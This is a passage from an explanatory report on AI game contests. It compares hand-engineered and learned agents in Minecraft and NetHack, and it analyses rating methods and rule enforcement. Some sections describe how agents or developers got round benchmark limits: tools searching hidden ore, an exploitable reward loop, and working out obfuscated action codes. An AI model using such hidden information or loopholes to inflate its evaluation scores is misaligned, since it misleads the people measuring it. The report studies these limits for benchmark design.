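| FindCave | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.58 | -0.20 |
| MakeWaterfall | -0.05 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
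| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| BuildVillageHouse | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.00 |

Shah and colleagues expected in their proposal that rescaling the ratings would stop any one task from having too much influence. Full rescaling gives every task the same spread of scores, but one entry can still score far above the others. With eleven entries, the highest possible score on a task is $10/\sqrt{11}$, or 3.02. KAIROS scored 2.81 on MakeWaterfall, while the other ten entries all scored between -0.76 and 0.21.

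The organisers would not divide by less than 1, which also gave the tasks different weights. The final scores had a standard deviation of 1.00 on MakeWaterfall, 0.75 on the animal pen, 0.55 on FindCave and only 0.09 on the house. Without that limit, obsidian would have won with an average of 1.28, followed by NotYourRL with 0.85, mina with 0.65 and KAIROS with 0.48.

That ranking would not have been fairer, however, because it would have magnified the tiny differences on the house task. Shah and colleagues report a typical error of about 0.7 in an agent's rating, so those differences were mostly noise. The limit worked as intended, but it also changed who won.

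GoUp's win in 2022 was more secure, since it would still have come first if any single task had been left out. If both MakeWaterfall and BuildVillageHouse had been left out, though, its average would have been 0.295, against 0.290 for UniTeam, which copied actions from demonstrations. Nearly all of GoUp's lead came from those two tasks, which it performed in large part with scripts.

### How well judges could tell agents apart

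In 2021, 80% of the judges' answers were draws. Even with thousands of comparisons, Shah and colleagues were unsure of the order of the top three. The ranking on their public leaderboard, which had far fewer comparisons, was completely different from the final one.

In 2022 the proportion of draws fell to between 27% and 44%, depending on the task. Milani and colleagues caution that this may be because they replaced a small group of contractors with crowd workers. They also chose the workers carefully, tested their knowledge of Minecraft, made them explain each choice, and threw out 417 poor answers. The agents had also improved, and the comparisons now included two experts and a random agent, which should have been easy to tell from the rest.

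A draw can mean that two agents did equally well or that both failed. In the KAIROS experiment, judges answered "None" when they thought neither player had solved the task, and TrueSkill treated this as a sign of equal skill. When the cloned and engineered agents met on FindCave, 44% of the answers were "None". Their almost identical ratings may therefore mean only that both often failed to find a cave. *CoArena* (2026) describes a newer system for comparing agents that records "both unacceptable" as a separate answer but still counts it as a tie in the ratings.

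Research on language models also suggests that draws are poor evidence of equal skill. Tang and colleagues studied three datasets in which users compared two models' answers. Draws depended more on the question than on how close the models' ratings were, and rating systems usually predicted results slightly better when they ignored draws. In BASALT, too, the proportion of draws varied by task, from around 30% for the cave and the waterfall to about 44% for the animal pen and the house.

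The ratings for human-like behaviour are a poor guide to what an agent learned. Judges found both KAIROS agents more human-like than the cloned agent, although only the cloned agent had learned all its behaviour from people. Goecks and colleagues think this is because the cloned agent lacked their hand-written routine for getting out of water and could get stuck there. On the house task, the KAIROS agents also replayed a real person's actions.

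### What finer questions add

When a judge picks the better of two videos, the choice doesn't show which part of the task made the difference. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) provides a dataset of more detailed answers from the 2022 contest, covering 17 players, with separate questions for each task. For the animal pen, judges reported whether animals could escape, whether there were two of the same kind, and whether the pen had a gate and stood next to a house. The dataset contains 27,905 answers that each compare two players.

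These answers show strengths and weaknesses that are not visible in the overall ratings. GoUp created waterfalls almost as reliably as the humans, but it did much worse at choosing a location and taking a picture. A script can pour water the same way every time, but it is harder to write one that recognises a beautiful view. On FindCave, GoUp was reasonably good at searching likely areas but often failed to find a cave. Milani and colleagues suggest that its cave detector was the weak point. That detector was learned, so more or better labels might have helped more than extra code.

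Milani and colleagues based the detailed results on only 394 comparisons between six players, fewer than seven for each pair on each task. Judges also saw only behaviour, so they could report that an agent had built a pen with a gate, but not whether it had learned to do so or was following a script.

After the contest, UniTeam's developers also measured how often agents succeeded at FindCave, because a TrueSkill rating ranks agents without showing what they can do. In *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset*, Malato, Hautamäki and colleagues (2023) counted an attempt as successful if an image classifier showed that the agent had spent more than five seconds in a cave. Their agent succeeded in 40% of attempts, while three cloned agents of increasing size succeeded in 15%, 25% and 30%. Unlike TrueSkill ratings, these figures don't depend on which other agents took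 part.

### Giving learning and engineering separate credit

To separate the contributions of learning and engineering, a contest would need to test an agent's parts in different combinations. One way to divide the credit is the Shapley value, an idea from game theory. It averages how much a part adds over every order in which the parts could be put together. For an agent with a learned part $L$ and an engineered part $E$, the learned part's share is

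$$\phi_L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[v(L) - v(\varnothing)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[v(L,E) - v(E)\right]$$

where $v$ is the success rate of each version and $\varnothing$ is a version with neither part.

KAIROS had three main parts: the learned navigation, the classifier and the hand-written code. Keeping or replacing each part gives eight possible versions, and the team tested two. The most useful untested version would keep the code but replace the classifier with simple hand-written rules, such as treating a dark screen as a cave. Another would keep both learned parts and replace the state machine with a network that learns from demonstrations when to switch between behaviours.

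Testing only one change to the full agent can be misleading, because parts can help or hinder each other. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) reports tests of all 32 combinations of five components in a language-model agent. On 100 school mathematics questions, the agent answered 22% correctly with tools alone, 24% with all five components and 43% with the best three. Some parts can't just be removed, since an agent without navigation would stand still. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) describes a benchmark that replaces each part with an alternative, as the KAIROS team did when it substituted random movement.

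Such tests would be expensive with human judges. The BEDD comparisons cost $14,849, or about $4.90 per usable answer. At that price, and if 30% of answers were draws, detecting a difference as small as the one between KAIROS's hybrid and engineered agents would cost about $2,800. Automatic measures of success would be cheaper for tasks like FindCave, but people would still have to judge whether a waterfall is beautiful.

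A full set of combinations would show how much a learned part helped, but not whether it had learned what people wanted. Learned navigation, for example, might raise the score just by keeping the agent out of lakes. A contest could check this by retraining the learned parts on demonstrations of a different goal while leaving the hand-written code unchanged. Malato and colleagues ran something close to this test when they gave their search method 100 new recordings for each of several other Minecraft tasks. It was the only method they tried that ever completed the two fighting tasks, and it did nearly as well as the best cloned agents at gathering wood and seeds. If the KAIROS team had retrained its waterfall agent on those recordings, the hand-written state machine would still have made it climb a mountain and pour out its bucket.

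## How large is the advantage of hand-engineering, and does it last?

In the 2021 MineRL Diamond contest, two teams finished in the top three both with and without hand-engineering. They scored about 6 and 28 times as many points when the rules allowed it. The looser rules also allowed far more training, so hand-engineering doesn't explain all of that gap. The advantage has since shrunk. General agents now obtain diamonds, and in September 2026 a language model won NetHack, where hand-written bots had taken the top three places in a contest five years earlier. But many current agents still use commands or tools that people wrote for one game.

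### One task under two sets of rules

Kanervisto and colleagues ran the same task in two tracks. An agent started in a random Minecraft world and had 15 minutes to obtain a diamond. It earned points the first time it obtained each of twelve items, from 1 for a log to 1,024 for the diamond, and its score was the average over 100 attempts. A perfect agent would score 1,571, while one that always made an iron pickaxe but never found a diamond would score 547.

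The intro track allowed any technique short of modifying the game, and any amount of training. The research track limited training to eight million steps in the game and banned hand-written behaviour, which the organisers enforced by reading code and disguising the agent's observations and actions. Six teams reached the top ten in both tracks. A dash marks teams that were outside the top ten in the research track's second round, for which the organisers retrained the finalists' agents. The ratio uses each team's latest research score in the table.

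| Team | Intro | Research, round 1 | Research, round 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinOrGoHome | 645.55 | 10.55 | 22.97 | 28 |
| X3 | 442.38 | 68.12 | 76.97 | 5.7 |
| zhongguodui | 349.97 | 11.08 | 8.84 | 40 |
| MCAgent | 323.82 | 17.70 | – | 18 |
| xianyu | 79.06 | 16.71 | – | 4.7 |
| PA-P | 69.50 | 54.94 | – | 1.3 |

Every team did better in the intro track, but PA-P gained very little from the extra freedom. The ratios also exaggerate differences in progress, because the points roughly double from one item to the next. An agent that always stopped at a stone pickaxe would average 99 points, not much more than X3's 76.97 in the research track. X3's intro agent made an iron pickaxe, three items later, in 70% of its attempts and found a diamond in 10%. WinOrGoHome's agent found 21 diamonds in 100 attempts, and those diamonds earned a third of its points.

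### What else differed between the tracks

The biggest confound is the amount of training. WinOrGoHome's intro agent trained on 2.5 billion frames, more than 300 times the research limit of eight million. The team also gave this agent custom actions and more detailed rewards. Nobody trained the same agent within that limit, so we can't tell from the contest how much of the factor of 28 came from extra training and how much from the team's knowledge of Minecraft.

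X3's result is better evidence about hand-engineering, because its intro agent followed hand-written rules for everything except chopping down trees. But the factor of 5.7 also includes the effect of the disguise, because intro agents could read their inventory in plain form, and a rule such as "if there are enough planks, make a table" needs that information.

The research track still included some human knowledge. In both tracks an agent could craft an item by choosing a single ready-made action, whereas a human player has to arrange the materials on a grid with the mouse. The organisers also chose the twelve items that earned points, so every agent could learn from the rewards what it needed on the way to a diamond.

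### Why a pickaxe is harder to learn than a tree

To make a wooden pickaxe, an agent has to craft a table, place it on the ground, look at it and choose the action for crafting the pickaxe. A developer can script these steps in a few lines, but a learning agent has to find the whole sequence by chance, because the last action does nothing unless the agent has completed every earlier step.

The agent also gets few chances to practise, since it needs only one wooden pickaxe per attempt. Eight million steps amount to about 444 full-length attempts, so even an agent that always succeeded would see the crucial action work only about 444 times, and a new agent nearly always fails. Kanervisto and colleagues measured how often the best agents obtained each item and found that the research agents' success rates fell sharply at the wooden pickaxe, while the best intro agent's did not.

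Chopping trees, by contrast, is easier to learn than to script. An agent spends much of its time near trees and needs several logs, so it gets plenty of practice at walking up to a trunk and hitting it. A developer who wants to script this has to write a rule that identifies trees from any angle and distance in a 64-by-64-pixel image.

The research teams looked for general ways to deal with rare events. When WinOrGoHome's research agent learned from demonstrations, it gave more weight to frames where the disguised inventory data changed a lot. This emphasizes moments such as crafting without anyone having to specify what the agent is crafting. X3 trained one network to choose between subtasks and others to carry them out. It scored almost twice the 39.55 of the best valid entry from 2020, but far less than it did with rules in the intro track.

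### NetHack in 2021

NetHack, a text-based dungeon game from 1987, provided a second comparison, this one without a limit on training. The player has to explore around 50 randomly generated levels, retrieve an amulet and "ascend" (win). A player who dies starts again in a new dungeon, and a winning game can take more than 100,000 steps.

*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty et al., 2022) describes a contest with separate prizes for the best agent that used a neural network and the best that did not. Each finalist submission played 4,096 games, and the type of character varied between games. The organisers ranked agents by number of wins and then by median score. No agent won a game, so the median score decided the result.

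Bots without neural networks took the top three places. The winner, AutoAscend, had a median score of 5,300, nearly three times that of the best neural entry. Its developers wrote a set of strategies, such as exploring a level or fighting, and rules for when one should interrupt another. In a fight, the bot uses a formula to score 34 possible actions and takes the one with the highest score. To avoid starving, it eats safe, fresh corpses, then food from its pack. If it is about to faint, it prays, but never within 500 turns of its last prayer.

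The prize categories understate the gap between hand-written rules and learning, because the best "neural" entry was a hybrid. Team RAPH used hand-written rules to choose whether its agent should eat, explore or fight, and only the fighting was learned. The runner-up in the neural category, KakaoBrain, trained its agents by reinforcement learning for ten billion steps each, but also used a good deal of game knowledge, including a redesigned set of actions and special rewards for five of the harder character types.

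AutoAscend was better than its rivals but not good at NetHack. Its median was only just above what players consider a beginner's score, while people who win average about 7 million points. The scoring also encouraged several agents to stay on the top levels of the dungeon, where weak characters were safer but could make no progress towards winning.

Hand-written bots had a long history in NetHack. An earlier bot called BotHack had won the game, mostly by exploiting a flaw that later versions removed (Quarantiello, Marzeddu and colleagues, *LuckyMera*, 2023). The LuckyMera framework, released two years after the contest, still relied mainly on hand-coded skills, and its agent's score would have put it in the contest's top six.

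### Training networks on the winning bot

A network might be able to learn the behaviour of a strong hand-written bot from recordings of its games. In *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023) recorded about 110,000 games played by the bot AutoAscend, totalling more than three billion steps. They modified the bot to log which of its eleven main strategies chose each action. They trained several kinds of network on the recordings, each for 48 hours on one graphics processor.

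| Agent | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 658 | 403 |
| Cloning with strategy labels | 931 | 614 |
| Cloning with a transformer added | 1,318 | 914 |
| Cloning with strategy labels, plus reinforcement learning | 1,551 | 972 |
| AutoAscend | 8,556 | 4,918 |

The strategy labels helped because a network could first predict which strategy the bot was following and then choose a keystroke that fit it. This is a learned version of the structure that AutoAscend's developers had written by hand. Adding a transformer, the type of network behind language models, helped even more when the agent learned only by imitation. But the best network's median score was still only a fifth of the bot's.

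Piterbarg and colleagues also varied the number of games from 10 to 100,000, and found that the mean score levelled off at about 1,000. Doubling the size of the network lowered the score. They concluded that more demonstrations and larger networks alone would not close the gap.

This conclusion applies to networks with fewer than 100 million parameters and two days of training, which is tiny by current standards. The networks also had only the terminal screen to learn from, although the contest software offered more detailed data. The experiment does show that copying a program's actions is a poor way to recover the knowledge in its code. For example, AutoAscend keeps a record of levels it has left and monsters it has seen, and a network trained on its keystrokes has to infer all of this.

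Piterbarg and colleagues put AutoAscend's lead in the contest at more than fourfold, while Hambro and colleagues put it at "nearly threefold". The figures probably differ because Piterbarg and colleagues compared AutoAscend with the best fully learned agent, which came third in the neural category behind RAPH and KakaoBrain.

### The Bitter Lesson and its critics

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that this kind of advantage does not last. In his account, researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a system, which helps in the short term, but then progress stalls. The breakthrough eventually comes from search and learning, general methods that keep improving as computing power gets cheaper.

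Sutton took his examples from the history of AI. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The same happened in Go twenty years later, with learning from self-play added to search. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

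The Diamond and NetHack contests support the first part of this argument, that built-in knowledge helps straight away. They can't test the rest, which is about what happens as computing power grows. Sutton also sets no time limit, so a hand-engineered win in any particular year is compatible with his view. This makes the essay little help to a team choosing a method for a contest with a fixed deadline.

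The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in "A Better Lesson", arguing that learning systems still depend on human ingenuity and that researchers should count its cost along with that of data and electricity. His main example was the convolutional network, which people designed so that it can recognise an object anywhere in an image without learning each position separately. Sutton had also mentioned convolution, but as one of the few general ideas that modern vision systems retain. For benchmarks, it matters a great deal whether a design is general, like convolution, which is useful for almost any image, or specific to one environment, like a rule for crafting pickaxes in Minecraft.

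Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher, objected that Sutton had overlooked data. He argued that a system can learn what it needs if it has enough data, but that it needs human knowledge when data are scarce. Computing power can replace data in a game like Go because a perfect simulator can produce as many games as needed. His argument fits the Diamond contest well because the research track deliberately limited data.

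It also explains why people still build hybrid agents. *VistaWise* (2025) describes a Minecraft agent that combines a store of facts about the game with an object detector. The developers needed 471 frames of gameplay to adapt the detector, while most of the agents they compared their agent with had used at least 160 million.

A recent case from robotics is closer to what Sutton predicted. Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI (2026) describes tests in which Anthropic asked people and AI models to program a four-legged robot. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the tasks alone, and people with AI help needed 181 minutes for the whole set. By May 2026, Opus 4.7 completed all but one of the tasks by itself in under ten minutes. Clark attributes the improvement to scaling up a general-purpose model, with no special work on robots.

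### Diamonds after 2021

General methods caught up with the contest's hand-engineered agents within about a year, at much greater expense. OpenAI's VPT, the 2022 model that later served as a starting point for BASALT, learned from about 70,000 hours of online Minecraft videos. Baker and colleagues first trained a network on recordings by paid players to identify which keys the player was pressing. They used this network to label the online videos with key presses, then trained VPT on them by behavioural cloning. After further reinforcement learning, VPT obtained diamonds in about 20% of ten-minute attempts, close to WinOrGoHome's 21%.

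VPT used an ordinary mouse and keyboard, so it had to craft by moving items around on the screen. The videos made this possible because tens of thousands of hours of play contain a great many wooden pickaxes, even though they are rare within one game. The developers still supplied some knowledge of the task by rewarding each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe during reinforcement learning.

The 2023 version of Dreamer learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without recordings of human play. Scientific American reports that it needed around nine days of continuous play to find at least one diamond, which takes an expert 20 to 30 minutes. Its learning algorithm was general, but it played a modified version of Minecraft that made the task easier. Dreamer earned a reward for each intermediate item, crafted those items with single commands like those in the MineRL contest, and could break blocks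 much faster than a normal player.

Its 2025 successor dropped these aids and returned to mouse and keyboard. Obtaining a diamond this way takes about 24,000 actions, according to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. The agent learned from 2,500 hours of recordings by VPT's paid players, with rewards that the researchers derived from events such as obtaining an item. It found a diamond in 0.7% of hour-long attempts, much less often than WinOrGoHome's agent, but the 2025 agent had no custom actions and never practised in the real game.

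Some research still uses ready-made crafting. *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents* (2026) tests an agent on the original MineRL task, which has separate actions for mining, crafting and smelting. Results on this task are still useful for comparing learning methods, but they provide little evidence of whether an agent could use the normal crafting menu.

Other developers no longer train agents specifically for Minecraft. Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) introduced an agent built on the company's Gemini language models that follows instructions in many 3D games. According to *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, nobody assigned roles or a plan to the four coding agents that finished Minecraft in October 2026. They divided the work, kept shared notes and wrote 2,783 programs, but those programs relied on Mineflayer, the ready-made library for controlling a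 character.

### Tools that find hidden ore

Besides shortening the code an agent has to write, a library like Mineflayer can give the agent information it has not observed. When an agent asks to mine diamond ore, hand-written code may search all the blocks that the game has loaded nearby, including those buried in rock, and send the agent to one it has never seen. BASALT's ban on extracting simulator data would have ruled this out.

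*EviCraft* (Yi, Zhang et al., 2026) measured how much this access helps by testing six language models under two conditions, with the same prompts, tools and Minecraft worlds in both. The tools could use either every block the game had loaded around the agent (full access) or only what the agent had recently seen or touched (restricted access). The score, out of 300, depends on how far an agent gets in an hour of game time towards opening the portal to Minecraft's final area.

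| Model | Restricted access | Full access |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 154.4 | 198.0 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 139.6 | 176.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 137.8 | 177.8 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 136.4 | 168.6 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 122.0 | 157.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 46.2 | 56.2 |

Full access mattered more than the choice of model. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored highest when all models had the same access, but all three Flash models beat its restricted score once they had full access. The Flash models reached a diamond in 32% to 40% of restricted runs and 76% to 94% of full-access runs. The smallest model gained the least, probably because it often couldn't use an ore even when a tool had found it.

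To check that the difference came from searching, Yi and colleagues split the game into stages and tested DeepSeek v4.1 Flash on each separately. When everything the model needed was in plain view or already in its inventory, it succeeded in 148 of 150 restricted attempts and 149 of 150 with full access. When it had to find something hidden, it succeeded in 41 of 150 restricted attempts and 125 of 150 with full access.

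Hiding this information only from the model does not solve the problem. In one test, two models received only what the agent could have seen, while their tools kept full access. This restored 70% of the difference in score for one model and 98% for the other. An agent's prompts and messages can therefore look fair even when the underlying code searches using information the agent could not have seen.

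Even with restricted access, the agents could see in every direction and recognise every block perfectly, and their hand-written instructions told them how deep to dig for diamonds. People using the same restricted tools found a diamond in 22 of 30 attempts, compared with 11 for DeepSeek, so the information was enough for a better search. Yi and colleagues did not test the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

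But they cite the Gemini team's agents as an example of agents whose tools had no such restriction. So the team's success is weak evidence that its agents could have found hidden resources without help from the library.

### NetHack after 2023

Hand-written code has continued to help general models in NetHack, too. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 language models that played either with the game's basic commands or with 78 hand-written skills, such as exploring a level or fighting a monster. The skills raised the average score from 84 to 318 and cut the cost of a game by 86%. GPT-5, the strongest model tested, reached the dungeon's fourth level in 84% of games with the skills and 3% without them.

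Larger models generally benefited more. In the Llama family, the hand-written skills let a 3-billion-parameter model get 1.7 times as deep into the dungeon and a 70-billion-parameter model 3.0 times as deep. If models simply outgrew such skills as they got bigger, the benefit would have shrunk. The skills also made learning faster. With the same number of training updates, two models improved their depth 7.2 times as much on average with the skills as with basic commands.

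Much stronger models can write such code themselves. A developer who blogs as Kenny (2026) reports in *An LLM Beat NetHack* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won the game on September 21, 2026, after 37,140 turns. In January, Kenny had been convinced that a model would need a carefully handcrafted harness, the software that connects it to the game. GPT-6 Astra wrote the entire harness itself, including helper programs for tedious tasks.

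This result is far better than any in the 2021 contest, where no agent came close to winning. But the model won only one of three attempts, and it could consult the game's source code. It also played a Valkyrie, one of the easier characters, while agents in the contest had to play all types. Its helper programs are as specific to NetHack as AutoAscend's rules, but a general-purpose model wrote them and could presumably write others for a different game.

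Researchers have started to measure this ability directly. *EdgeBench* (2026) includes writing a NetHack bot among its 134 tasks. In *Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026), models played ten games of NetHack, revised their own tools and notes, then played ten new games, repeating this for 40 rounds of revision. Claude Opus 5.5 raised its mean score from about 2,000 to about 6,000 without any change to the model itself.

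Most of the other models gained little from the same opportunity. Claude Opus 5's score rose from about 1,500 to 1,900, while GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 570 to 420, although it had been the most efficient learner on board games. Even Opus 5.5 ended below AutoAscend's mean of 8,556, as recorded by Piterbarg and colleagues, though the experimental set-ups differed.

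## Can rules, disguised interfaces and prizes discourage hand-engineering?

Rules and disguised interfaces can keep much task-specific code out of an agent, but they don't stop developers from choosing an algorithm that suits the task. The organisers of MineRL Diamond banned hand-engineering and, in 2020, encoded the game's controls so that people could not read them. Contestants still built agents whose parts matched the stages of the game. BASALT's organisers allowed hand-engineering and offered extra prizes for interesting research. Those prizes went to teams that relied on learning, but the contest's scores were no easier to interpret.

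### What the Diamond rules banned

In 2019, AIcrowd's *Competition rules* required teams to train a model "without relying heavily on human domain knowledge". The rules for the second contest, AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2020*, dropped the word "heavily". Teams could not add rewards based on their own knowledge of Minecraft, put together actions by hand, or process the agent's observations in ways that relied on knowledge of the game.

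Guss, Milani and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions*, use three pairs of methods to show where the line ran:

| Part of the agent | Allowed | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | A curiosity bonus for unfamiliar situations | A bonus for coming across a particular object |
| Switching between behaviours | A controller that learns when to switch | A controller that switches on a condition the developer wrote |
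| Observations | Acting on every second frame, using the last two observations | Running a hand-written edge detector on the image |

AIcrowd gave similar examples for actions. A developer could not add an action that walked forward for two seconds, or one that broke a log and then placed a crafting table.

All the allowed methods would work unchanged in another game, while most of the forbidden ones would not. The edge detector was forbidden even though it finds outlines in almost any picture, so that rule was stricter than it needed to be to exclude knowledge of Minecraft.

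Contestants soon found borderline cases. In a 2019 contest forum thread, *What is considered an internal reward?*, they asked whether they could rescale the rewards, which ranged from 1 to 1,024 and could make training unstable. They also asked whether they could train part of an agent on only some of the rewards. One contestant wanted to use a learning algorithm to extract rules from the demonstrations, then freeze those rules. The rules would come from data rather than a developer, but an inspector reading the finished agent could hardly tell the difference.

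By 2021, AIcrowd's *challenge rules* for the research track banned all hard-coded processing of observations except frame-stacking (showing the agent several recent frames at once). This was stricter for teams but easier to enforce, because inspectors no longer had to decide whether code relied on knowledge of Minecraft.

### Inspection, retraining and altered worlds

In the first round of the 2019 contest, teams submitted trained agents, and a committee read the code of the best ones. Thirteen teams reached the final, where they submitted only their training code. The organisers then trained each agent themselves for six days, starting from random weights (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020, *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning*). They deleted every file larger than 4 MB so that no team could include a network it had trained beforehand.

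Each agent could practise for 8 million frames (about 111 hours of play), including frames it skipped. Because the organisers ran the training, they could enforce this cap exactly, and a team gained nothing by using extra data or computing power at home. But retraining does not remove hand-written behaviour. A script for crafting a pickaxe works just as well on the organisers' machine as on the developer's, so someone still has to read the code.

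The cap also makes hand-engineering more tempting, as Max Welling's argument about scarce data would predict.

To make such knowledge less useful, the organisers changed how the game looked. *The MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (Guss, Codel and Hofmann, 2019) describes a dataset of more than 60 million frames of demonstrations, recorded so that they could be replayed with different textures and lighting. An agent in the final therefore saw the same unfamiliar textures in the demonstrations and in the game. A network could learn what trees now looked like, while a hand-written rule that identified trunks by their shade of brown might fail.

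Re-running entries also helped with a different kind of shortcut. AIcrowd's 2019 *Announcement* of the first-round scores reported rewards that should have been impossible. An old version of the software contained a loop that agents could exploit for extra reward. The organisers fixed it, told teams to retrain, and promised to re-run the top entries that had used the old version.

The new textures did little to stop teams from choosing actions by hand. All of the top nine teams in 2019 reduced the set of actions, for example by removing those that human experts almost never took. Milani and colleagues report that teams put a great deal of effort into this. The final also used a slightly altered set of actions, but the actions still had readable labels, so a developer could see which ones were worth keeping. Milani and colleagues proposed removing the labels and scrambling the actions the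 following year.

### How the disguise worked

In 2020 the organisers trained a pair of neural networks to translate between the game and a code that people could not read. The encoder turned data about the agent's inventory into a list of 64 numbers, which the agent received along with an ordinary image of the game. The agent then output another 64 numbers, each between -1 and 1, which the decoder turned into an action, such as walking forward while looking left. The organisers encoded the demonstrations in the same way so that agents could learn from them.

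The networks had to scramble the actions without losing any. Let $X$ be the set of valid actions and $Z$ the set of all lists of 64 numbers between -1 and 1. The organisers trained the encoder $g$ and the decoder $f$ to make this loss as small as possible:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_X}\left[d(f(g(y)), y) + \text{Hinge}(g(y), Z)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{Unif}(Z)}\left[\text{Hinge}(f(z), X)\right]$$

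The first average is over actions $y$ drawn from the game's own set, and the second is over codes $z$ drawn evenly from $Z$. The loss has three terms:

- $d(f(g(y)), y)$ measures how much an action changes when the networks encode it and decode it again. For continuous values, such as a camera angle, it is the squared difference. For choices between options, such as which item to craft, it is the cross-entropy, which is low when the decoder gives the right option a high probability.
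- $\text{Hinge}(g(y), Z)$ penalises the encoder for producing numbers outside the allowed range. It equals $\sum_i \max(|z_i| - 1, 0)$, where $z_i$ are the numbers in the code, so it is zero when all 64 are between -1 and 1.
- $\text{Hinge}(f(z), X)$ penalises the decoder when it turns an allowed code into an action that the game would not accept.

The first two terms let an agent perform any valid action $y$ by choosing its code $g(y)$. The second term keeps that code inside the allowed range, and the first makes the decoder turn it back into $y$. The third term ensures that the game receives a valid action whatever the agent chooses.

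Trained networks satisfy these conditions only approximately, but Guss and colleagues reduced the error to $10^{-12}$ or less. To keep different actions distinct, the code also needed at least as many dimensions as the original data. They chose 64 dimensions because that was enough to meet this requirement and few enough for agents to learn within the computing limit.

### A disguise for three actions

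Suppose a game has only three actions and the code has two numbers instead of 64. The organisers train one pair of networks for the practice round and another for the final:

| Action | Code in practice | Code in the final |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | (0.8, 0.1) | (-0.3, -0.8) |
| Hit | (-0.5, 0.6) | (0.9, -0.2) |
| Craft | (-0.2, -0.7) | (0.1, 0.7) |

Suppose also that the decoder picks the action with the nearest code. An agent that chooses (0.7, 0.3) will then walk, because this point is 0.22 from the code for walking and more than 1.2 from the other two.

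Each term of the loss penalizes a different mistake the networks might make early in training. If the decoder receives the code for crafting but gives crafting a probability of 70%, the first term is $-\ln 0.7$, or about 0.36. If the encoder places crafting at (-0.2, -1.4), the second number is 0.4 too low, so the second term is 0.4. If the decoder turns some code into an instruction to walk at a strength of 1.2, but the game accepts only values from 0 to 1, the third term is 0.2.

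Suppose a developer works out during practice that (-0.2, -0.7) means "craft" and writes a rule that sends this code as soon as the agent has wood. In the final, the nearest code to (-0.2, -0.7) is the one for walking, so the agent walks when it should make a table. A learning agent does not have this problem, because the organisers retrain it on demonstrations that use the new codes.

New codes stop a developer from reusing memorised numbers, but a program could still work out what the new numbers mean. The organisers never encoded the image, so the program could look for codes that make the view slide to the left and conclude that they turn the agent to the right. It would work equally well on the codes in the final. Only the rules prevented this, because AIcrowd counted any attempt to bypass the obfuscation as a violation. The same disguise would probably be weaker today, because a current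 coding agent could probably write most of such a program.

### How contestants responded

Many teams dealt with the code by using k-means to cluster the encoded actions from the human demonstrations. This algorithm sorts points into a chosen number of groups. It starts with a guess at the centre of each group, then repeatedly assigns every point to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its points until the centres settle. The agent then picks from a numbered list of centres instead of having to find a good combination of 64 numbers.

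In the three-action game, the recorded codes would pile up at three points, and k-means would find them without any information about what they meant. Real Minecraft actions are messier because players combine movements with camera turns. Among the finalists, michal_opanowicz used 120 clusters and NoActionWasted used 150. NoActionWasted had first tried and failed to train its agent directly on the encoded actions.

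The organisers had encouraged this approach. All their example agents used k-means, and they published a tutorial on it, MineRL's *K-means exploration*. Like the hand-picked lists of 2019, clustering leaves out actions that people rarely take, but it uses the demonstrations to identify them. It also works unchanged on a new code or a different game, so it counts as a general method.

Clustering can also leave out actions that an agent needs. karolisram (2021) reported in *Obfuscated actions + KMeans analysis* that agents sometimes ended up with no action for looking up. NoActionWasted found that rare but important actions disappeared when it used too few clusters. The team MajiManji responded with a separate list of "necessary" actions, which people took only a few times but in most of their recorded games. Its agent occasionally tried these at random.

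MajiManji's rule doesn't mention any Minecraft item, and it would work with any code. But a developer is much more likely to think of it after noticing that a few rare crafting steps determine how far an agent gets.

### Knowledge that the disguise could not hide

The organisers did not disguise the rewards, which showed how far an agent had got. An agent earned 1 point for a log, 2 for planks, and 4 each for a stick and a crafting table, so a total of 11 meant it had all four. A total of 19 meant it also had a wooden pickaxe.

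At least three of the seven teams that scored in the final used the rewards to divide up the task. HelloWorld trained a separate network for each stage and another to choose between them. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2021) write in *SEIHAI*, their paper on the entry, that it "fully takes advantage of the human demonstrations and the task structure". Rabbits split the task into ten parts, each with its own network, and MajiManji trained separate agents for different subtasks.

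It's hard to say whether this is hand-engineering. The same code could run on any task that gives rewards in stages, and the networks still had to learn what to do at each stage. But it would be useless in BASALT, where the tasks have no rewards. Guss and colleagues acknowledge that contestants expected Minecraft's usual mechanics and chose algorithms to suit them, such as these hierarchical methods. They suggest also training each team's code on a different game encoded in the same way, which would be a kind of held-out task.

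The organisers deliberately left the image undisguised to encourage research on learning from pixels. Only new textures and the ban on hand-written image processing protected that part of the interface from hand-engineering. Hand-written image rules can be useful in Minecraft. In the unrestricted track a year later, X3's agent used simple colour masks to recognise certain blocks and avoid dying, according to Kanervisto and colleagues.

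A restriction can lose much of its effect if it leaves one source of information open. Yi and colleagues found this when they hid buried ore from language models but not from the models' tools.

### Lower scores in 2020

Scores in the final fell after the organisers introduced the disguise:

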